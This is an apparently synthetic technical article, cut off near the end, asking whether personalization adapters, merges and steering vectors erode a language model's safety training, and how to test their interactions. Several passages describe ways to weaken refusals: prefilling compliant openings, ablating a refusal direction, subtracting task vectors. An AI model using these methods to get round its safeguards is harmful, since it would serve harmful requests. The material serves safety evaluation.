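# Combining personal preference modules with safety training in language models: is the result predictable?

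## Preference modules, safety training and the ways of combining them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A company normally trains one such model and serves it to everybody, though people differ in the tone, length and content they like. Personalization fits the model to one person. The simplest way is to put information about that person into the prompt. The other way is to attach a *preference module*, a small add-on that makes the shared model follow one user's tastes. The module can be a trained change to the model's weights (the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs) or a vector that shifts the model's internal state while it runs.

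Before anyone attaches a module, the shared model has normally gone through *safety training*, the part of its post-training that teaches it to refuse or otherwise handle harmful requests. The developer tests the safety-trained model on such requests, while whoever builds the module tests whether the model with the module attached suits the user. Few people have studied whether the combination behaves as both sets of tests would suggest. Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey of the field, complain that researchers analyze personalization techniques "in isolation rather than in composition". The experiments that combine components mostly use modules for a role, a skill or a personality trait, and seldom a real person's module, so applying their results to personal modules requires a further inference.

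A user might want blunt, informal answers without caveats. If she asks whether thawed chicken can go back in the freezer, she wants "yeah, if it thawed in the fridge", without a paragraph on food hygiene. This preference is harmless, but refusals tend to be formal, apologetic and full of caveats, so a module that moves the model away from that style may also make it less likely to refuse. That would matter if she, or someone borrowing her account, asked for something the model should refuse.

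She could get some of what she wants by typing her wishes into a settings box. Luo and colleagues call this non-parametric personalization, because the information enters with each query and the weights don't change. Parametric personalization gives her her own weights, $\theta_u = \theta + \Delta\theta_u$, where $\theta$ is the shared model and $\Delta\theta_u$ is her module. The preference then persists without taking up room in the prompt, but it becomes harder to isolate or remove.

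### Fine-tuning and the LoRA update

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. At each step, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the text in the examples more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so it produces a complete new model for each user. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, each new model is a 350-gigabyte file. Hu, Shen and colleagues calculated in *LoRA* (2021) that storing models for a hundred users would take 35 terabytes.

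Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns only a compact change to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted layer turns its input $x$ into

$$h = W_0x + BAx,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The two thin matrices together make up a LoRA adapter, and they hold $r(d+k)$ numbers. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, or about 16.8 million. At rank 8 its adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, which is 0.4 percent of that.

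Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model is initially unchanged. After training, an engineer can add $BA$ into $W_0$, which adds no running time, or keep the adapter separate and swap it for another user's. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two kinds of matrix in each layer, which cut the file for a customized GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customized versions then take up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model.

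A small adapter file can still have a large effect on a model. A rank-8 adapter can change a layer's output only within an eight-dimensional space, but its rank doesn't limit how large that change can be. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288.

### How a user gets a module

The direct route is to train one adapter per user. A well-known version is OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User", PEFT being parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, write its objective for a user $u$ with history $H_u$ in roughly this form:

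$$\Delta W_u^* = \arg\min_{\Delta W}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta \oplus \Delta W,\; H_u).$$

Training looks for the weight change that, when added to the shared model, best predicts what this user wrote or chose. The objective uses only her history and has no term that rewards the model for continuing to refuse, so it keeps refusing only to the extent that this training doesn't change that behavior.

Keeping a separate adapter for each taste of each user takes storage, and a user with a short history provides little training data. In *MTA* (short for "merge-then-adapt"), Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) address both problems by reusing adapters trained on other users. They cluster users by their histories, pick the most active user in each cluster as an "anchor", and train an adapter for each anchor. For a new user, they find the two anchors with the most similar histories and average their adapters,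 giving the closer anchor more weight. They merge this average into the model, freeze the result, and train a very small private adapter on top of it with the new user's few examples.

On LaMP, a benchmark of personal tasks such as tagging films the way a given user would, this method got 44.4 percent of the film tags right, against 41.7 percent for one adapter per user. In predicting the star rating a user would give a product, it reduced the average error from 0.243 to 0.198. Every accuracy reported for the film task is a multiple of 1/72, which suggests 72 test items and a lead of two, so the film result may be weak evidence. On news headlines, the score is ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words with the headline the user really wrote. The private adapter alone scored 0.176, the adapters borrowed from other users alone scored 0.237, and both together scored 0.240, so nearly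 all the gain came from the borrowed adapters. The blunt user's module could therefore also include her two anchors' other preferences.

A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, can produce an adapter for each user without training one individually. In Tan and colleagues' Profile-to-PEFT (P2P), the base model first summarizes the user's history. A frozen text encoder then turns the summary and a few relevant past items into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork takes that list and a label for each layer and matrix, and outputs the corresponding $A$ and $B$. Tan and colleagues trained it across many users at once so that its adapters would predict those users' later behaviour. Generating a new user's adapter takes 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds to train one. The hypernetwork took seven and a half hours to train.

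With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the shared model, P2P raised average accuracy on the classification tasks from 50.5 percent to 58.0. Training a separate adapter for each user gave 56.8 percent, and putting the user's full history in the prompt gave 57.5. P2P's main advantage over the long prompt is therefore speed (40 milliseconds per query instead of 462). Much of what the hypernetwork generates for these tasks is probably the same for every user. For users unlike those in the training set, accuracy rose from 53.2 percent without personalization to 58.1 with their own profile, but it also rose to 57.0 with a random profile.

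Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, moved the procedure onto the phone. In this Google design, the phone's own language model reads up to eight examples of the user's writing, and a set of small extra networks uses the model's output to generate an adapter for that same model. They tested it on writing an Amazon review as a particular customer would, using the one-billion-weight Gemma 3. On a scale from 0 to 100, ROUGE-1 was 33.06 with a single adapter shared by all users, 33.27 with an adapter trained for each user, and 34.08 with the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork improved on the shared adapter for 77 percent of users, and per-user training did so for 60 percent. Per-user training had only two steps on eight examples, which is a realistic limit on a phone but does not show what the method can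 do at its best. When Augenstein and colleagues gave the hypernetwork another user's examples, the score fell to 31.93, below that of the shared adapter, so the generated adapters do carry information specific to a user.

All these gains are gains in fit. Augenstein and colleagues measured word overlap and prediction error, and the main experiments on MTA and P2P add accuracy, rating error and, for P2P, marks from a language model acting as judge. None of them sends the personalized model a harmful request. Tan and colleagues do discuss risk in their ethics section. They warn that a hypernetwork could write a user's prejudices into the weights, and that someone could craft a profile whose adapter makes the model subtly persuade or mislead. Nor could a developer run a full safety test on every adapter when each takes half a second to make, or comes into being on the user's own phone. The developer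 would have to test the hypernetwork on a sample of profiles and hope that the sample covers the awkward ones. (Researchers have also used hypernetworks to write adapters for safety policies, which turns the same device to the opposite purpose.)

### What safety training changes

Developers mostly teach refusal in two ways, and often use both. They fine-tune the model on example conversations in which a harmful request meets a refusal. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: people compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that score well. As Luo and colleagues set it out, training maximizes the average of

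$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\bigr],$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives that answer, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ the same probability in a reference copy of the model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the copy, and $\beta$ sets its size. The outcome is a change of weights like any other. It can involve the same matrices that a preference module will later adjust, and no label in the model's file reserves particular weights for refusing.

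Refusal also depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their counterparts without safety training, token by token, on harmful answers, and found the difference concentrated at the start. If an attacker forces the answer to open with a few compliant words, a safety-trained model will often go on to comply. Similarly, a model without safety training tends to finish a refusal that has been started for it.

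This matters for the blunt user because tone also shows in the opening words. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the safety-trained model opens with a refusal 98 times in 100 on some harmful request. The odds of refusal are then 49 to 1, and their natural logarithm is about 3.9. If a module that makes "I'm sorry, but" less likely everywhere lowers that logarithm by 2, refusing openings fall to about 87 in 100 and complying ones rise from 2 to about 13. Testing the module only on harmless questions, such as those about chicken and freezers, would show that the apologies had gone but would miss the drop in refusals.

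Refusal can also be studied inside the model. Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*, which can be pictured as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed a *refusal direction* by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. In 13 open chat models, they found that removing the part of the activations along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. Other directions may matter too, but the experiment shows that this one strongly influences refusal. A module could therefore weaken refusals by shifting activations along this direction, without removing anything the model has learned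 about harm.

### Task vectors and merging rules

To combine modules, one needs a common form for them. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, supplied it with the *task vector*, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from:

$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\tau.$$

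When the scaling factor $\lambda$ is 1, the sum is the fine-tuned model. A smaller $\lambda$ applies less of the change from fine-tuning, and a negative one moves the weights in the opposite direction. A LoRA adapter's task vector is $BA$ in the matrices it adapts and zero elsewhere. Safety training also has a task vector, which is the weights after the training minus the weights before it.

Adding task vectors worked well in the original experiments. With CLIP, an image model, and eight classification tasks, adding two task vectors kept 98.9 percent of the accuracy of two separate specialist models, on average. The best model combining all eight kept 91.2 percent. The vectors were mostly close to perpendicular, except where tasks resembled each other, as with two sets of digits, one handwritten and one photographed. The language experiment is more relevant to safety. Ilharco and colleagues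 fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57 percent of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8 percent to 0.8 percent, with little loss of fluency, while a random vector of the same size changed nothing. A task vector can therefore encode a disposition that matters for safety, and subtracting the vector can weaken that disposition. Similarly, a preference vector that points partly against the safety change would cancel some of it.

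Ilharco and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying values on held-out examples of the tasks they cared about. Someone who tunes a preference module this way, using only preference examples, will set its strength without checking how it affects refusals.

*Merging* means adding or averaging several weight changes into one set of weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, survey the many rules for doing so. They name a shared starting model as perhaps the most critical condition, since models fine-tuned from the same weights tend to stay close enough for the points between them to work too. The common rules all have the form

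$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\, M(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n),$$

and differ in $M$:

- **Task arithmetic** adds the task vectors, each with its own coefficient if desired.
- **TIES** keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, picks one sign for each weight, and averages the entries that have that sign.
- **DARE** sets each entry to zero with probability $p$, multiplies the survivors by $1/(1-p)$, and then adds. With $p$ at 0.9, one entry in ten survives, at ten times its size.

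TIES and DARE are designed to reduce interference between task vectors. When one vector raises a weight and another lowers it, simply adding them gives a value in between, which may suit neither task. Song and Zheng describe the choice of sign in TIES as a majority vote, but the formula takes the sign of the sum, so one large change can outweigh several small ones. Suppose three modules change a weight by +0.1, +0.1 and −0.9, and all three entries survive the trimming. The sum is −0.7, so TIES uses −0.9 and discards the other two. If the large entry belongs to a tone module and a small one to safety training, the safety change to that weight is lost.

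LoRA adapters bring a complication of their own. One can average the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, or average the thin matrices first and multiply afterwards. With equal weights, the second procedure gives

$$\tfrac14\,(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1).$$

Each adapter now has a quarter of its strength instead of half, and the last two terms pair one user's $B$ with the other user's $A$, a combination that no training run produced. Two programs described as merging adapters can therefore return different models. Merging can also combine one person's preferences, as in Personalized Soups, a 2023 method that blends modules trained for single preferences.

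Two modules' effects on behaviour may not add up even when their weight changes add exactly. Suppose the modules change a layer's matrix $P$ by $P_1$ and $P_2$, and the next layer's matrix $Q$ by $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The combined effect, $(Q+Q_1+Q_2)(P+P_1+P_2)$, contains the terms $Q_1P_2$ and $Q_2P_1$, which are absent when either module is tested alone. Real networks also have dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, which can create further interactions.

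### Stacking, choosing and steering

*Stacking* means applying or training one component on top of another, in sequence. The private adapter in MTA is an example. The stacked layer computes

$$h = (W_0 + W_{\mathrm{merged}})\,x + B_uA_u\,x,$$

which is still a sum, so the finished weights look like those of any merge. The difference lies in the training. Li and colleagues trained $B_uA_u$ with the borrowed adapters already in place, so it corrects the errors of that particular model. Anyone who later replaces the borrowed part leaves the private adapter correcting errors that are no longer there. The same thing can happen underneath a whole stock of user adapters when a developer updates the safety training of the shared model.

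A service can also keep every adapter separate and choose one for each request. Different users' adapters are then never combined, so developers only need to test each adapter with the safety-trained model. This approach uses more memory and is somewhat slower. Hu and colleagues note that once engineers have merged an adapter into the weights, they cannot easily process requests from different users in one batch. If one person has several modules, such as one for work and one for friends, the service must also have a way to choose which to load, and safety then depends partly on that choice.

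*Steering* leaves the weights unchanged. While the model runs, the operator adds a steering vector $v$ to the activations of some layer, $h \leftarrow h + cv$, with a strength $c$ that can change from one request to the next. Unlike a LoRA adapter, whose contribution $BAx$ depends on the input, a plain steering vector at a given strength adds the same push whatever the request, so a vector for casual chat also acts on a request for a weapon. A common method for making a bluntness vector is to average the model's activations over blunt answers and subtract the average over polite ones, much as Arditi and colleagues obtained the refusal direction. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, then adding $cv$ moves the activations along it by $c\,(v\cdot\hat r)$. An engineer can measure the sign and size of $v\cdot\hat r$ for the blunt user's vector. If caveats lie on the same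 side as refusals, $v\cdot\hat r$ is negative, and turning up her bluntness pushes that layer's activations toward compliance at every token where the operator applies the vector.

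## What predictable composition means and how it is tested

An engineer who measures $v\cdot\hat r$ before switching on the blunt user's steering vector has a forecast of what it will do to refusals. Whether that makes the combination predictable depends on what one wants to know, and from what evidence. At least four claims go under the word:

- Tests of the parts forecast the test of the whole. If the model still refuses with module A attached, and also with module B attached, it will refuse with both.
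- Effects add. If A raises the share of harmful answers by 2 percentage points and B raises it by 3, the two together raise it by 5.
- Order does not matter. Applying or training A before B gives the same behaviour as B before A.
- A cheap measurement made beforehand, such as the angle between two weight changes, forecasts how the combination will behave.

Any one of these properties can hold while another fails. Adding two task vectors gives the same weights in either order, but the resulting model can still be unsafe. Effects that don't add can still be easy to predict if they follow some other rule.

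A developer who tests each module separately and then lets users combine them is assuming that the test results will hold for the combination. No general guarantee supports this assumption. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it together if it requires something from each. For example, one agent might know a door code while the other can get to the door. The proof is about what agents can do, so it can't be used to estimate how often two adapters go wrong together.

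### Adding weights and adding behaviour

Effects on behaviour need not add even when weight changes do, and the size of the gap can be estimated. Let $\theta_0$ be the safety-trained model, $a$ and $b$ the two modules' weight changes, and $s(\theta)$ a safety score, for instance the *harmful-response rate*, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content (papers often call it the attack success rate). To second order around the base,

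$$s(\theta_0+a+b) \approx s(\theta_0) + g^\top(a+b) + \tfrac12\,(a+b)^\top H\,(a+b).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives how far changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. The last term multiplies out to $\tfrac12 a^\top Ha + \tfrac12 b^\top Hb + a^\top Hb$. A test of A alone picks up $g^\top a + \tfrac12 a^\top Ha$, and a test of B alone picks up the same terms in $b$. Neither test contains $a^\top Hb$, so

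$$s(\theta_0+a+b) - s(\theta_0+a) - s(\theta_0+b) + s(\theta_0) \approx a^\top H b.$$

The change a module causes on its own is its *main effect*. The quantity on the left is the *interaction*, the change beyond the sum of the main effects.

An interaction can be large even when both main effects are zero. Suppose a model had only two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero, and its score were $s = xy$. Module A sets $x$ to 1 and module B sets $y$ to 1. Either module alone leaves the score at zero, but together they raise it to 1. The two changes are also perpendicular, so the near-right angles that Ilharco and colleagues found between task vectors don't rule out an interaction. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) proves that when the loss is exactly quadratic, the damage that merging does to a task depends on lengths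 and angles weighted by $H$, and that ordinary lengths and angles don't determine it. Real losses aren't quadratic, though, and in a small transformer experiment Moayedikia's measure tracked merging damage no better than the plain size of the updates did.

The formula also suggests that the effects of weak modules should nearly add, because if both modules run at strength $\alpha$, the main effects shrink roughly in proportion to $\alpha$ and the interaction in proportion to $\alpha^2$. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, looked for the strength at which this stops holding. They trained short LoRA updates for three language tasks on nine models with 82 million to 7 billion weights. They compared the shift that a pair of updates caused in one layer's activations with the sum of the two separate shifts. At 30 percent strength, the mismatch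 stayed below 15 percent of the separate shifts' total size on every model. At full strength, it exceeded 15 percent on four of the nine models and reached 32 percent on the two largest.

Some of that mismatch came from adding the adapters' thin matrices instead of their products. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko added the products, the median mismatch fell from 18 to 13 percent, but most of the models that had failed still failed. The tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, included no harmful requests, so the results apply to refusals only by analogy. Still, lowering the strength of both modules seems a sensible first step when they work poorly together.

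Nobody computes $H$ in full for a large model, because $H$ has a row and a column for every weight. *MAP* (2024), a method for choosing merging strengths, instead merges two task vectors at, for example, 20 different pairs of strengths $(c_1, c_2)$, scores each merged model, and fits a quadratic in $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the scores. The fitted coefficient of $c_1c_2$ estimates $a^\top Hb$. The scores are usually accuracies, but the algebra also allows a refusal score.

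### The two-by-two test

The most direct way to find an interaction between two modules, A and B, is to test four models: the base, the base with A, the base with B, and the base with both. Say A is the blunt user's tone module and B is one she uses for writing crime stories. In this invented example, the base gives harmful answers to 2 percent of harmful requests, the model with A to 4 percent, the model with B to 5 percent, and the model with both to 15 percent.

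Simple addition predicts 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 percent for the pair, so the interaction is 8 percentage points. But percentage points are only one way of measuring an effect. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which deals with the same problem for two medical treatments tested together, sets out three:

| Scale | Predicted rate with both modules | How far the observed 15% departs from it |
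|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7% | 8 points higher |
| Ratio of rates | 10% | 1.5 times as high |
| Odds | 9.7% | odds 1.64 times as high |

For the last row, A multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 2.04 and B multiplies them by 2.58. Multiplying the base odds of 2 to 98 by both factors gives odds of about 0.107, or a probability of 9.7 percent. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so this is the prediction if effects add on the log-odds scale.

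With 15 percent observed, all three scales show an interaction in the same direction. If the pair had scored 9.7 percent, the interaction would have been 2.7 points on the first scale, zero in odds, and very slight in the opposite direction in ratios. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the general rule that if two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale. Anyone who reports that two modules "do not interact" therefore has to name the scale, preferably before running the test. Percentage points are probably the right choice for a company that is accountable for each harmful reply. Log-odds are more useful for testing whether the two modules do anything together that they don't do separately, because a rate has little room to fall near zero or to rise near 100 percent.

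The choice of scale also changes $H$. Effects that add exactly in log-odds still interact when measured as rates, because the rate is a nonlinear function of log-odds. The second-order formula approximates this interaction as $p(1-p)(1-2p)\,\Delta_A\Delta_B$, where $p$ is the base rate and the $\Delta$s are the modules' effects in log-odds. In the example, this gives 1.3 points, about half of the true 2.7. The modules more than double the odds, and with effects that large, the terms the formula omits are no longer small.

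Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because each estimate combines the errors of four tests. With 400 separate prompts for each model, the interaction of 8 points has a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 13. On the odds scale, the same counts give a factor of 1.64 with an interval from 0.6 to 4.5, which includes 1, or no interaction. Even A's own effect of 2 points has a margin of error of 2.4 points. Sending the same prompts to all four models usually narrows these intervals, because some prompts are harder than others for every model.

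Training a module again on the same user's history with a different random seed would give a somewhat different module, and testing on more prompts can't remove this variation. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) dealt with this by training every configuration twice, with different seeds. The paper covered five design choices for building small language models, with no preference modules or safety tests, but the same method applies. The large gains mostly added up, and several smaller interactions appeared again with the second seed. One component, a gate on the attention layers, improved the baseline by 0.019 (in units of the training loss) when added alone, but made almost no difference when averaged over combinations with the other components. Conversely, a preference module could look harmless when added alone to the base model but weaken refusals once other modules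 are present.

### When order matters

For stacked updates, such as the private adapters in MTA, the order of training can matter. Take a single gradient step of size $\eta$ for each of two tasks. The step on A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$, which changes B's gradient by about $-\eta H_B g_A$, so the step on B comes out slightly different from what it would have been at the start. Subtracting one order from the other leaves

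$$\theta_{A\to B} - \theta_{B\to A} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B),$$

where $g_A$, $g_B$, $H_A$ and $H_B$ come from the two training losses. The earlier interaction $a^\top Hb$ comes from the safety score and stays the same when $a$ and $b$ change places. A pair can thus have a large interaction and no order effect, or the reverse.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used the formula to predict which of two training orders would be better for a third task. In instruction tuning and preference training, the prediction was right 98 to 99 percent of the time after one step on each dataset and 72 to 73 percent of the time after twenty, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko ran a harder test, estimating the formula on one sample of examples, taking the training steps on a second and measuring the effects on a third. The predicted and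 actual differences between the two orders then had a median cosine of 0.04, which indicates almost no relation. When they reused the same examples instead of drawing separate samples, it was 0.999. More than half of their pairs needed step sizes outside the range they had allowed, so their result doesn't support the prediction but doesn't quite refute it either.

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, studied order with methods that engineers apply to finished models. They ran 417 compositions, with Llama-3 8B as the main model, drawn from knowledge editing (rewriting particular facts), compression (removing weights or storing them in fewer bits) and unlearning (removing hazardous knowledge). None of these is a preference module, though one of the editing methods was LoRA. For a success measure $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, and fixed settings,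 they score each pair in two ways:

$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(\kappa_{i\to j},\, \kappa_{j\to i}), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |\kappa_{i\to j} - \kappa_{j\to i}|.$$

Their formula for order-free error uses a minimum where their prose describes a maximum, but their results fit the maximum. Edit success was 0.70 when they edited facts with MEMIT and then pruned a quarter of the weights with Wanda, and 0.95 when they pruned first. They report an order sensitivity of 0.24 for this pair and an order-free error of 0.05, where a minimum would have given 0.30. Order-free error therefore measures the result of the better order, which suits an engineer who controls the order. For safety, the worse order may be more relevant, because a user's module may come before or after an update to the shared model's safety training.

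Order made a difference in most pairings of editing with compression, and the better order depended on the method. GPTQ and AWQ both store weights in fewer bits, but editing first worked better with GPTQ and compressing first worked better with AWQ. The effect of order varied even more with unlearning. With gradient ascent, a crude method that trains the model to make unwanted text less likely, LoRA edits succeeded completely in one order and failed completely in the other. With RMU, which is designed to disturb the model's activations only on hazardous topics, order changed edit success by at most 0.01 for all three editing methods.

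The gap of 0.24 for MEMIT and Wanda is less reliable than it looks. Edit success was 0.85 when 35 percent of the weights were pruned after editing but only 0.70 when 25 percent were, and it's hard to see why heavier pruning would do less harm. The same pair had an order sensitivity of 0.00 on a Mistral model and 0.01 on a Yi model. Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that order effects are mostly similar across models, except when editing is paired with compression. On this evidence, a developer who finds a safe order on one model would have to check it again on another.

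### Choosing what to test

The harmful-response rate depends on the prompts and on who marks the answers. A *static test* sends every model the same fixed list of prompts. In an *adaptive test*, the tester adjusts the prompts to each model, as an attacker would, until one draws a harmful response or the budget runs out. A fixed list makes the four models in a two-by-two test easy to compare, but it can miss a weakness that only the combined model has. An adaptive test can find such a weakness if the attack starts afresh on each model with the same budget, but prompts tuned only against the base model may miss it.

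Different prompt sets can also rank models differently. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares static tests with a benchmark that generates new prompts, and finds correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 between that benchmark and two static tests of refusal. These correlations show fair agreement, but not enough for one kind of test to replace the other.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that when an expert runs an adaptive test of a hundred probes, each building on the last, the whole test counts as one trial. To judge how much a failed attack proves, the tester also has to know how the same campaign fares against models whose safety is already known. Suppose it breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that this model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If it breaks 90 percent of both kinds, a failure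 doesn't change the odds.

Another language model usually marks the answers, since people can't read tens of thousands of them, but how well this works is disputed. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful requests in Bengali, two judge models marked the same 15,822 answers and rated 53.6 and 50.0 percent of them harmful. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and they ranked the tested models almost identically. However, judges that agree can both be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on answers to adversarial prompts and finds that the judges often perform near chance, partly because a judge that works on one model's answers does worse on another's. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that performance also varies by subject, with judges better at spotting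 violent content than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

With preference modules, the judge may mistake style for harm. A blunt answer without caveats may look more harmful than a polite one with the same content. If this error were the same for all four models, it would mostly cancel out of the interaction. Suppose instead that the judge marks the first three models correctly but wrongly flags 8.6 percent of the harmless answers from the combined model, because its style is the most unusual. The measured rate of harmful answers would then be 15 percent instead of the true 7 percent, and the judge's errors would account for the whole interaction in the worked example. People can check for this by marking a sample of answers from each of the four models without knowing which model wrote them.

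A model can also easily get a low harmful-response rate by refusing too much. Over-refusal tests check for this using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a set of 580 prompts of twelve types, each including both safe and unsafe prompts. Some of the unsafe prompts are safe ones with the redeeming detail removed. Such sets help distinguish a module that makes the model refuse less of everything from one that makes it better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Most current models seem to trade one error for the other. In *SSP-Bench*, the models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a correlation of 0.84), and the Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 percent on safety but answered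 only 78 to 84 percent of the harmless borderline questions.

Judges are more dependable on over-refusal than on harmful compliance. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports strong agreement between two judges on over-refusal and much weaker agreement on harmful compliance, probably because a refusal is easier to recognize than a harmful answer. The choice of prompts still matters a good deal, since a model that looks well balanced on one over-refusal benchmark may refuse heavily on another.

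A broken model can also look safe. Kolbeinsson and colleagues measured unlearning with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and computer security, where guessing scores 25 percent. The original Llama-3 scored 58 percent, and RMU lowered that to 29. Compressing the weights to two bits each with GPTQ, without any unlearning, lowered it to 25, which counts as perfect unlearning on this measure. But the two-bit model was also guessing on MMLU, a broad exam in the same format, where it scored 24 percent and the RMU model scored 57. Similarly, a merge that turns answers into gibberish would reduce the harmful-response rate in a refusal test to zero. Each of the four models therefore needs a test of ordinary ability alongside the safety test. The ability test can't replace the safety test, since the order of MEMIT and Wanda made no difference on MMLU.

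### How many prompts, and how many pairs

Suppose the combined model gets 400 harmful prompts, the size of the widely used static test HarmBench, and gives no harmful answer. The largest rate that this result leaves plausible is the $p$ at which a clean run would still happen 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^{400} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.0075.$$

The rate could thus be as high as 0.75 percent, or one harmful answer in 134 such requests. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of prompts. Comparing two models takes many more prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. Testing for an interaction involves comparing four models.

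The bound assumes independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain families of rewordings. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 400 prompts count as about 210 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.4 percent. Testing only one answer per prompt can also mislead, because the model picks its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds prompts that produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test, so it doesn't cover the blunt user's requests if they are of another kind.

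The number of combinations is a worse problem. A service with 1,000 modules has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs, and testing each with 400 prompts would mean generating and marking almost 200 million answers. If every pair had a true harmful-response rate of 0.5 percent, about 13 percent of them, or some 67,000 pairs, would produce no harmful responses in 400 prompts by luck alone, misleading the developer. There are also 166 million possible sets of three. Keeping the modules separate would leave only 1,000 models to test, but this isn't possible with methods that build one user's module out of other people's.

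The developer could test a random sample of pairs. If 299 pairs all turn out well, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of pairs are bad, but that could still be almost 5,000 pairs, and the sample doesn't show which ones. Statisticians have designs that need fewer tests because they test several modules at once. Sengupta needed only 16 of the 32 possible combinations to estimate every main effect and pairwise interaction among five components, but could not tell some pairwise effects from three-way ones. A design of this kind needs at least as many tested combinations as there are unknown effects, which is 500,501 for 1,000 modules and all their pairs. To test fewer combinations, the developer has to assume that most interactions are negligible or find a measurable property of the modules' weights that identifies the pairs worth testing.

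## Interference between adapters

According to one argument, separately trained adapters change a large model's weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so they barely affect one another and an engineer can simply add them. If this is correct, developers could skip most of these tests. However, the relevant experiments mostly combine adapters for skills, subjects or images, not for users' preferences.

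### Cross terms

Some interference comes only from adding adapters incorrectly. A program that adds two adapters' thin matrices before multiplying them produces the wanted terms $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, but also the mismatched products $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, called cross terms. Merging four adapters this way produces four wanted terms and twelve cross terms.

Take two rank-one adapters for a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Adapter 1 copies the first input to the first output, so $B_1 = (1,0)^\top$ and $A_1 = (1,0)$. Adapter 2 copies the second input to the second output, so $B_2 = (0,1)^\top$ and $A_2 = (0,1)$. Then

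$$B_1A_1+B_2A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

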